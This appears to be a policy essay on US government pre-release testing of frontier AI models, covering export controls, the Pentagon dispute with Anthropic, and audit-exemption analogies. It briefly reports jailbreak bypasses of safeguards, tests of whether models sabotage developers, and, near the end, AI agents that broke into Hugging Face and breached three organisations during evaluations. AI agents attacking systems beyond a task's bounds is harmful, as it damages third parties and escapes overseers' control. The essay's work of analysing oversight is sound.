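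In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick which red-team reports supported the decision and whether other developers would receive similar letters. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, had objected in 2023 to using the Defense Production Act for the reporting duty.

### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, and notes that a filter for one known technique does nothing about unknown ones. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that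 summarizes CAISI's view fairly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- To detect and address security risks proactively.
- To work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases.
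- To inform the government of malicious activity.

The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided no right of appeal.

Anthropic separately promised government evaluators "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised staff to work with the evaluators and computing power for their tests. The three commitments don't expressly include early access, although "protocols" for future releases could easily cover it. Further testing was therefore part of Fable's return, but it is less clear that Anthropic had to promise early access to its next model. Less than a month after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models, Lutnick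 described what sounded like a licensing decision. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, CyberScoop reported.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the government, the Pentagon. Their dispute over military use of Claude followed a $200 million contract they signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

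In early March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied that label to an American business. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| Statute | Court | First ruling | Main ruling |
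|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 27 August: designation unlawful |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 8 April: declined to pause the designation | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin wrote that invoking national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington judges applied a different test, without disputing her conclusions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported their holding that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, whatever its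 motives, would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered authorised. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the old reporting duty, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position", since the government was also calling the company a risk. The government does not seem to have carried out the threat. It based the designations on procurement law and the June directive on export law.

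Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI remained in place despite the export controls and the Pentagon dispute. In June, CAISI's researchers were testing Fable's safeguards while the Defense Department was removing Claude from its systems. Sacks denied that the export controls were related to the dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to them by celebrating his own decision to drop Anthropic. Other developers could reasonably have concluded that the government's treatment of a company depended partly on the company's politics.

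### Did the directive make access compulsory?

The best evidence that access was no longer fully voluntary comes from Kessler. At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Executive Order 14409. An unnamed administration official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. A developer that hears both statements has little reason to treat the 30-day review as optional.

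OpenAI's behaviour fits this reading. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June, two weeks after the directive, an unnamed developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The developer called this a "short-term step" while it helped to develop a repeatable process. Spencer Fane identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and describes the voluntary framework as "coercive in practice". OpenAI changed how it launched the model, but it might have agreed to the request even without the directive. Anthropic had chosen a staged release for Mythos Preview in April without one, and Trump had signed the order providing for trusted partners before Fable's launch.

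Anthropic's conduct also changed. Before the directive, Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In September the company appeared to follow a White House request to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The comparison is imperfect, because delaying a foreign test does a company far less harm than recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed that.

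Developers did not all face the same pressure. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July without an announced testing agreement, and no export controls on it are publicly known. The official who spoke to Axios said other models fell below the bar set by Mythos, so developers of weaker models had less reason to fear restrictions. The threat of export controls also cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic gave access in 2024 and 2025, before the government had used such controls against a particular AI model.

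### Did it make cooperation less attractive?

Anthropic had tested Fable with the government and announced the launch in advance, but still lost its best models at 90 minutes' notice. A competitor might conclude that giving the government early access brings delay and scrutiny but no protection. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage companies from being open with the government, Nolan reported. Evaluators' findings may even have counted against Anthropic. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, but did not say what CAISI had found before the directive.

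A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Testing a model with officials does not entitle a company to ignore a later finding. But Anthropic had a good case that an hour and a half was too little time to examine a report and repair a safeguard, especially if, as its source said, officials gave no details of the threat.

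Early testing may still have helped once the models were offline. CAISI's researchers knew Anthropic's systems from earlier work, which probably made it easier to check the new safeguards within 18 days. But a company planning a launch would much rather know that its product will stay on sale.

The directive could have made companies more willing to hand over models and less willing to discuss the models' weaknesses. A developer cannot hide a product that is on sale, so refusing access risks government action. It can more easily delay telling officials about a jailbreak, or not mention a minor one. Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but the company will usually be the first to judge which ones are significant.

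## Does the revocation work as a natural experiment?

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 makes a poor natural experiment. It ended a duty to send the government confidential reports, but outsiders can observe only whether developers gave evaluators access to their models and published results, neither of which the order required. The duty had also barely come into use, and it ended for every American developer on the same day.

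A natural experiment is a change from outside that lets an observer compare behaviour with and without it, as if it had been assigned in a trial. Suppose two neighbouring states require restaurants to file hygiene reports, and a court strikes down the rule in one for reasons unrelated to hygiene. Inspectors in both states score kitchens the same way before and after the ruling. If kitchens get dirtier only where the rule ended, the rule was probably helping to keep them clean. The example has what a researcher needs: a change from outside, a before and an after, a comparison group, and a measurable outcome.

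### Confidential reports, visible substitutes

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act keeps companies' reports to the Commerce Department confidential. If ten companies had sent detailed red-team results throughout 2024 and stopped on 20 January 2025, outsiders could have seen exactly the same system cards and published government tests as if no company had ever sent any. Some companies probably did reply to the department's survey, but nobody outside government can compare the replies with what came later.

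We could use access and publication as proxies for reporting if all three rose and fell together. A company that had compiled its results for officials could have published a version of them with little extra work, and officials who read worrying results might have asked to test the model themselves. In that case, ending the reporting duty would have reduced all three. But a company that no longer reported in private might publish more to reassure its customers. Without knowing which effect was stronger, we can't tell whether a fall in publication would suggest that the duty had worked or that it hadn't.

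The Commerce Department could fix part of this problem by publishing totals, such as how many companies reported red-team results in 2024 and how many have volunteered them since. Totals would presumably not expose any one company's secrets unless they covered only one or two companies.

Access is also hard to measure because the amount of public information changed over the same period. NIST has apparently published no detailed results for an American model since late 2024, and CBS News reported that the White House kept its 2026 testing framework secret. A fall in the number of known tests could therefore mean that evaluators tested less, or only that they and the developers disclosed less.

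"Tested" can also mean different things. Google wrote in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that outside groups had spent "a number of weeks" on an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and could turn off its safety filters. They did not test the final version. Judging by its label, the version they used dates from 6 May 2025, about six weeks after the public could first try the model. A researcher could reasonably record this either as an outside test before the final release or as no test before public use.

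### A promised repeal of a light duty

The revocation is most like a natural experiment in that the change came from outside. Developers did not choose it, and its timing depended on an election rather than on how well they were testing their models.

The revocation did not surprise companies. The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, and Trump won the election 76 days before he revoked it. A company could have stopped preparing for quarterly reports in November. If companies changed their behaviour early, comparing the periods before and after 20 January would understate the revocation's effect.

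This affects the entire "before" period for government access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements a month after the platform appeared, and both published tests came after that. We therefore don't know how much access US evaluators would have had if developers had expected the duty to last.

The duty was also too light to have much effect. A company that had answered the only known survey had little to stop doing when the duty ended. We would expect little change even if strong mandates work very well, so finding no change would be almost no evidence about the effect of a law requiring regular tests and government access.

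### The missing comparison group

After 20 January 2025, no American developer was still under the reporting duty, so there is no comparison group that still had to file reports under it.

The computing threshold might have provided a comparison group. Companies whose largest model fell just short of 10^26 operations did not have to report red-team results under the interim terms, while those just above it did. A researcher could have compared the two groups before and after the revocation. But the Commerce Department did not name the companies above its thresholds, so outsiders can't confidently sort developers into the two groups.

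Foreign developers are another possible comparison group, since an American order had less influence on them. But they also deal with different governments and customers. If a Chinese company gave US evaluators no early access, the revocation would very probably not be the reason.

### Difference-in-differences with the known releases

The remaining option is to compare companies that had testing agreements with companies that did not. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. If two shops both lose customers in a wet month, but the one that raised its prices loses 30 more, the method attributes those 30 to the prices and the rest to the weather.

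The outcome is the share of releases with public confirmation that US evaluators had early access. The "after" period has to end on 4 May 2026 because NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day, leaving Meta as the only company in the group without one.

| Group | Before the revocation | After, to 4 May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (agreements) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | −62.5 points |
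| Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (no announced agreements) | None known (0%) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0 points |
| Gap between the groups | 100 points | 37.5 points | −62.5 points |

The two early releases are the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The three later ones are Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4.1. The calculation is (37.5 − 100) − (0 − 0) = −62.5 percentage points.

The evidence does not support the apparent collapse in early access at the companies with agreements, because nobody has publicly established whether US evaluators had early access to the other five releases. If they did, the share after the revocation was also 100%, so there was no change. Adding GPT-5.5, which OpenAI reportedly gave the government before launch, would make the later share four of nine, or 44%. The share before the revocation is just as uncertain, since it is based on two models chosen because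 the institutes published their tests. Adding one more release from late 2024 to which the evaluators had no early access would cut it from 100% to 67%.

There may also be unknown early tests of Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI models in the later period. Each would raise that group's share by one seventh and so lower the result by another 14 points. The known releases are therefore compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one.

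Complete records would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still not measure the duty's effect. To see why, let *d* be the effect of the duty on early access, *a* the effect of having an agreement, and *t* the effect of everything else that changed for all companies between the two periods. Let *h* and *k* be the two groups' usual levels of access.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
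|---|---|---|---|
| With agreements | *h* + *a* + *d* | *h* + *a* + *t* | *t* − *d* |
| Without agreements | *k* + *d* | *k* + *t* | *t* − *d* |

The duty ended for both groups, so both lose *d*. Subtracting one group's change from the other's therefore gives zero, however large the duty's effect was.

A nonzero result would have to come from something that changed for only one group, and the obvious candidate is the agreements. If their effect went from *a* to a new value *b*, the result would be *b* − *a*, the change in an agreement's effect after the revocation. The gap between the groups within a single period also reflects the agreements, but it equals *a* plus the difference between *h* and *k*, so it combines the effect of signing with any greater openness the signers already had.

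The duty's effect could still be visible if it differed between the two groups. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic took their agreements more seriously while the government could also demand reports. But that effect would look the same as any other change in how the agreements worked, including their renegotiation by May 2026.

There are also too few companies for a firm statistical conclusion. Suppose US evaluators had early access to every model from the two companies with agreements and to none from the other four. There are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six, so even if agreements made no difference, this pattern would occur one time in 15, or 6.7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out chance, so even the clearest possible split would fall short. Counting releases instead of companies does not solve the problem, because one company's releases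 mostly reflect the same policy.

### What UK AISI's experience can add

UK AISI has had early access to models even though no British law required developers to provide it. A mandate is therefore not necessary for early access, at least at some companies.

British records could also allow a better comparison, because they cover many of the same models. If OpenAI had stopped showing new models to the American evaluators in 2025 but kept showing them to the British ones, the cause would probably have been something in the United States. If it had stopped showing them to both, a change within the company or the industry would be more likely. Comparing two governments' access to the same model also removes the differences between companies that distort the calculation above.

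That comparison needs a list of which models each institute received and when. No complete list is public, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, notes that when a developer refuses UK AISI early access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Developers and evaluators both have reasons to publicise a successful test, so refusals are probably missing more often than successful tests. According to Mint, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which implies that it tests selected important models rather than every release.

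American policy also interfered with the British evidence in 2026, through the White House's September request and presumably through the June export controls. The roughly seventeen months between the revocation and the export controls are therefore more useful. But even a full British record for those months would cover only access, so it could not show whether American companies stopped sending reports to Washington.

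### When Britain lifted compulsory audits

Accounting researchers have had much better conditions for studying what happens when governments lift a checking requirement. British private companies have to file their accounts publicly, and many once also had to have them independently audited. In 2004 the government raised the main turnover limit for audit exemption from £1 million to £5.6 million. Many companies could then choose whether to keep their auditor, and anyone could look up what they chose.

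Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, used the change to study credit ratings. An audit can improve a company's rating by providing assurance, because an outsider has checked the figures. Choosing to have one can also send a signal, because a company with something to hide is less likely to pay for a check it could avoid. When the law requires every company to have an audit, lenders can't tell which companies would have chosen one anyway.

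The two researchers separated these effects by concentrating on companies that had an audit both before and after the exemption.

| Choice after the exemption | Assurance | Signal to lenders | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the audit | Unchanged | Positive | Tended to rise |
| Dropped the audit | Lost | Negative | Tended to fall |

A company that kept its audit gave lenders the same assurance as before, so the best explanation for its upgrade is the good signal it sent by choosing to keep the audit. A company that dropped its audit lost that assurance and sent a bad signal at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 rise from 60 to 63 for companies that keep their audit and fall from 60 to 52 for companies that drop it. The three-point rise measures the effect of the good signal. We can't subtract three from the eight-point fall to find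 the value of assurance, because the bad signal may affect ratings more than the good one does.

This result gives opponents of compulsory audits a good argument, which is that a mandate hides useful information about which companies would have chosen an audit. ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits* made this argument in Singapore when the government was considering a wider exemption. The usual reply is that companies left to themselves will buy too few audits, because suppliers, lenders and others benefit without paying. The ratings study does not settle this dispute, because it shows that lenders learned something from companies' choices but not that the accounts stayed as reliable.

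The companies that kept their audits were not a random sample. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (Dedman, Kausar and Lennox, 2014) found that companies were more likely to buy a voluntary audit if they were riskier, wanted to raise capital, had owners who could not easily monitor the managers, or had shown more demand for assurance under the old rules. The paper concluded that companies choose an audit when it is in their interests. It also found a trend away from audits over time, so a study of only the first year would have missed part of the change.

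### Exempting American companies from auditors' checks

US evidence on the accuracy of companies' own claims is closer to the problem with system cards. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, makes larger listed companies hire an auditor to check their internal controls. Internal controls are procedures that catch errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. Smaller listed companies still have to say whether their controls work, but many don't need an auditor to confirm it.

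Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what this exemption saved and cost from 2007 to 2014. According to a summary on freewritings.law (2018), their sample included 5,302 exempt companies. About 9.3% of the exempt companies that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and the researchers estimated that auditors' checks would reduce this to 5.8%, a drop of a little over a third.

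| Estimated effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies left problems unfixed | $719 million |
| Fall in market value delayed because companies did not disclose problems | $935 million |

The savings come to about $73,000 per company over the whole period. They went to the shareholders of every exempt company, while the costs fell only on shareholders of the companies that misreported. Adding the two costs together would overstate the loss, because the $935 million is a delayed decline, and investors who sold before the bad news emerged gained at the expense of those who bought. The other cost alone is estimated at almost twice the savings.

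These figures depend on assumptions because the researchers had to infer which companies were hiding weak controls. The savings are also uncertain. GAO, which examines federal policies for Congress, notes that auditors' bills usually don't list the cost of this check separately.

Investors apparently saw some value in the checks. *To exempt or not to exempt non-accelerated filers* examined share prices around 4 November 2009, when news emerged that smaller companies would get a permanent exemption. Prices fell, and most of the losses were at companies that did not comply voluntarily. This fits the signalling explanation from Britain.

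A later exemption points the other way. In 2020 the US securities regulator exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the auditor's check. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised in 2024 to study the results) found that exempt companies rarely kept the check by choice. It also compared them with companies just above the revenue limit, which still had to have the check, and found no measurable decline in the exempt group's reporting quality.

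McCallen and colleagues counted the serious weaknesses in companies' controls. If researchers depend on companies to disclose such weaknesses, this measure could miss the misreporting that Ge and colleagues were looking for. But McCallen and colleagues also looked at errors in the accounts and unusual bookkeeping adjustments, and neither increased. The two studies covered different exemptions and outcomes, so both could be right. Together they suggest that removing an outside check can do harm but does not always do so.

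### Which lessons carry over to AI

The finding about companies' interests probably carries over best. Many companies drop a check once it is no longer required, and those that keep it usually have a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to sign testing agreements in 2024, so their continued cooperation is weak evidence about what xAI or Meta would do. The British trend away from audits is also a reason to be cautious about early results. Evaluators still had substantial access in the summer of 2025, but developers' habits could have weakened later.

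The American studies support some scepticism about safety claims that no outsider has checked. A developer that calls its safeguards effective is in much the same position as a company that calls its controls effective. The studies' percentages do not apply to AI, because auditors follow established standards for accounts and AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

The signalling result fits AI less well. Britain's exemption gave companies their first chance to show that they wanted an audit, because the law had previously required one. Executive Order 14110 never required companies to give government evaluators access to their models, so OpenAI and Anthropic could signal by granting access before the revocation as easily as after it. The end of the order's reporting duty might have revealed which companies would report voluntarily, but the reports are confidential. A signal also has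 to reach someone who can reward it. Lenders could look up whether a British company still had an auditor, but AI companies' customers often can't find out whether government evaluators saw a model before its launch.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. In the study by Ge and colleagues, investors in the misreporting companies bore the losses from the hidden problems, so they had a reason to demand better checks. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the developer's shares or used its products. AI companies may therefore have less reason to keep up voluntary checks than the audit studies suggest.

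## What besides a federal mandate could explain the pattern?

Practical benefit best explains why OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving US evaluators access to their models in early 2025, when no American or European law required it. In 2026, models' growing hacking ability probably mattered more, given that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements about a month after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. State and European laws help explain what companies published in 2026, but gave them little reason to let the US government test their models.

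A good explanation has to account for why some companies cooperated and others held back. In 2025 Google and Meta faced much the same laws and competitors as OpenAI, yet neither had an announced agreement with US evaluators.

### European and state law

A company that tests its models to comply with EU or California law has little reason to stop when the US government drops a requirement. If other laws replaced the federal duty, testing and disclosure should have increased as each law took effect, mostly at the companies it covered. These laws can't explain the pattern in the first months of 2025, because none of them yet imposed duties on frontier developers.

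| Law | Dates | Testing by outsiders | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Code published in July 2025; obligations apply from August 2025; European Commission can enforce them from August 2026 | Expected for the most advanced models, with exceptions | Mainly to the Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Public report before a frontier model's release |

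The EU code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk. They must give these evaluators enough information, time and computing power, and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs without permission, which matters to government testers because their questions could reveal what they know about weapons.

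The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a company skip the outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must not create a materially different kind of risk, must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks (apart from small gains that don't add to the risk), and must have no known differences that would make it materially more dangerous. A cheaper, weaker model could often meet these conditions, but a new flagship model rarely will, since its developer usually wants it to beat the old one.

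Mostly the same companies signed the code and gave US evaluators access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all signed the safety chapter, and all five had agreements with CAISI by May 2026. Meta is not on the Commission's list and had no CAISI agreement in late June. This overlap could be a coincidence, since if one of the six companies were missing from each list at random, the same company would be missing from both one time in six. It may also reflect a general attitude to oversight, since a company that dislikes outside scrutiny would probably avoid both.

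The code does not require companies to choose CAISI. It defines independent evaluators to exclude anyone whom the developer controls or who depends on the developer financially or operationally. A government body easily meets that definition, but a private firm can too. All five CAISI agreements also came before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

Companies could see the European requirement coming before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported that the first draft of the code, from November 2024, already called for independent expert testing before deployment, possibly by the EU's AI Office. Some companies may have kept testing in early 2025 because they expected to need it later. But Google, which also sells its models in Europe, released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring weeks before publishing the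 model's safety report.

California's SB 53 better explains publication. The law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe what third parties did. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a system card can contain all of this. The law therefore mostly required Anthropic to do what it was already doing.

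SB 53 doesn't require companies to use third-party evaluators. Companies have to disclose the involvement of outside evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized the final law for having no robust requirement for third-party verification.

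If SB 53 drove publication, companies should have published safety reports more promptly from January 2026. Meta's detailed report on Muse Spark and xAI's card for Grok 4.20, both published that April, are consistent with this, but xAI launched Grok 4.5 in July without a card. That launch would have broken the law if SB 53 covered the model and xAI had not published the required information elsewhere.

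Legal duties in New York and Illinois came too late to explain much of the pattern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that in June 2025 both states were still considering bills that included annual third-party audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies could only prepare for it during 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

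### The hope of a federal bargain

Developers may have offered access hoping to secure a federal law they favored or avoid one they opposed. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and several companies described what they wanted in submissions that March.

| Company | Position on testing | What it wanted from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Purely voluntary" cooperation, including testing at secure federal sites | Relief from state laws, liability protection, classified threat intelligence, an easier route to contracts |
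| Anthropic | Keep US AISI and its agreements; require tests if evidence shows critical national security risks | More government capacity to test, including classified computing |
| Google | Voluntary evaluations where government has "unique expertise" | A federal override of state laws on frontier models; foreign governments' acceptance of American tests |

OpenAI (2025), which counted 781 AI-related state bills that year, came closest to proposing an explicit trade. It suggested exempting companies that worked with the federal government from state rules on frontier model security. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised the proposal as relief from state rules "in exchange for voluntary access to models".

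OpenAI was offering access that it already provided. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most leading AI companies had volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. This makes the offer look less generous, but it helps explain why OpenAI kept cooperating after the revocation, because the company could hardly bargain with its access agreement if it had just stopped honouring it.

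The timing only partly fits the explanation that the companies accepted testing to head off state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047, and Sam Altman said at the time that he preferred national arrangements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. If the companies had wanted only to defeat it, they could have lost interest in testing after the veto, but both let evaluators examine new models in the following months. They may also have expected more state bills, and by March 2025 there were hundreds.

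The bargain explains other companies' behaviour less well. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked for much the same relief from state laws as OpenAI did. It also proposed "home government" testing, in which other countries would accept an American evaluation instead of running their own. That would have given Google a commercial reason to work with US evaluators, yet the company announced no agreement with them for almost 14 months. Meta also wanted protection from fragmented state rules, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, but Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta's submission mostly argued for open models.

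Anthropic (2025) told the White House that developers like itself "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and it didn't tie its recommendations on testing to relief from state laws. A company trying to avoid a mandate would be unlikely to suggest when testing should be mandatory.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, so the administration could not deliver its side of the bargain alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws without first announcing any new testing agreements. By May 2026, the prospect of a compulsory federal review may have been a stronger incentive for companies than the hope of relief from state laws.

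### What government evaluators can offer

Companies may let government evaluators test their models because the evaluators do useful work that private testers can't easily match. A biologist at a private firm can ask a model about dangerous pathogens, but may not know which details a real weapons programme would need. Officials with security clearances can use classified information to judge whether an answer would help such a programme or only sounds alarming. They may also know which attacks foreign intelligence services are using.

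If this was the main motive, companies with the most dangerous capabilities should have given access first and continued whatever happened to Executive Order 14110. They should also have wanted to cooperate more closely after evaluators found real weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic fit these predictions well. Both fixed flaws that government testers found in 2025, and Anthropic gave testers more internal information than the published accounts of 2024 describe.

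Anthropic's March submission also helps fill a gap in the record for early 2025. In its own tests, Anthropic had found "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The company wrote that it had validated these findings through voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It released the model 35 days after the revocation and sent the submission ten days later. Taken at face value, this means US evaluators worked on a new Claude model in the weeks when the revocation's immediate effect should have appeared.

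However, Anthropic's footnote for the exercises cites its June 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exercises may have involved an older model. Anthropic also didn't state whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested before its release. This is still the best evidence that access continued without a break, but it is not conclusive.

The evidence is firmer for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The Future of Life Institute lists CAISI among nine outside organisations that tested it, covering cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the model's safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release lasted between two and three weeks.

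Seven of those nine organisations were not government bodies. SecureBio tested biological risks, Pattern Labs tested hacking skills, and METR examined whether the model could automate AI research or sabotage its developers. A company that wants outside criticism can therefore get much of it without involving the government. xAI told the institute that it had given unnamed outsiders more than five weeks with a version of Grok 4 that had no safety training or filters. If that is accurate, xAI, which then had no announced agreement with CAISI, gave private testers longer access than OpenAI gave anyone for GPT-5.

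The practical benefit also doesn't explain why Google waited to make a public commitment. In March 2025 it wrote that government evaluation was "particularly valuable" for national security, weapons and cyber threats. Microsoft later gave almost the same reason for its own agreement. Google may have had private contact with CAISI, or may have thought its models were not yet dangerous enough to justify the trouble.

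Nor does the benefit always outweigh other considerations, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, apparently at the White House's request.

### Contracts, customers and liability

Developers also had a financial reason to take part in testing. OpenAI suggested that companies that volunteered for testing should get "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security projects. An agency buying a model may want to know that government experts have examined it, and a bank or hospital might find that reassuring too.

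Anthropic's testing agreement with federal evaluators survived both Trump's instruction to agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Contracts alone don't easily explain this, because a company that cooperated mainly for federal contracts should have lost interest when it lost them. Anthropic may have hoped to win the business back, so this doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

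If companies test their models to reassure customers, they should prefer tests whose results customers can see, in system cards or in reports by well-known private evaluators, and care less about government tests that stay secret. This fits the 2026 record fairly well, since OpenAI publicised its four outside evaluators while almost nothing became public about what American officials found in its models.

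Customers had apparently not made such tests a general condition of buying AI products. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended clearer insurance rules for AI risks and audit requirements in public procurement to encourage companies to accept audits. Those steps would have been less urgent if insurers and buyers already insisted on audits. They also note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential acquirers and security testers. Since companies can manage confidentiality when they have a business reason to, it is a poor excuse for refusing all outside scrutiny.

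Liability could encourage or discourage testing. A developer that let experts test its model can tell a court that it took reasonable care. But if those experts warned about a flaw that later caused harm, the test shows that the developer knew about it. This may be why OpenAI wanted liability protection for companies that took part. Google went further and argued that developers should not be responsible at all for misuse by their customers.

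### The shocks of 2026

Sudden changes in what models could do, or evidence that companies had lost control of their models, would probably affect several developers at about the same time. Either would matter most for companies with the strongest hacking models and would have no effect in early 2025.

Claude Mythos Preview fits this description. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026, three other companies signed CAISI agreements in May, and Trump signed the order on covered frontier models in June. A model that can break into computer systems makes government knowledge of cyberattacks more useful and officials more insistent. The shock strengthened both motives at once, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate them.

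The incidents companies disclosed that summer came later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a cyber evaluation. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

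These incidents can't have caused the May agreements or the June order, because nobody outside the companies knew about them then, and the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. They are a much better explanation for what happened in the autumn. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies signed the White House Accord. OpenAI announced its four evaluators in November.

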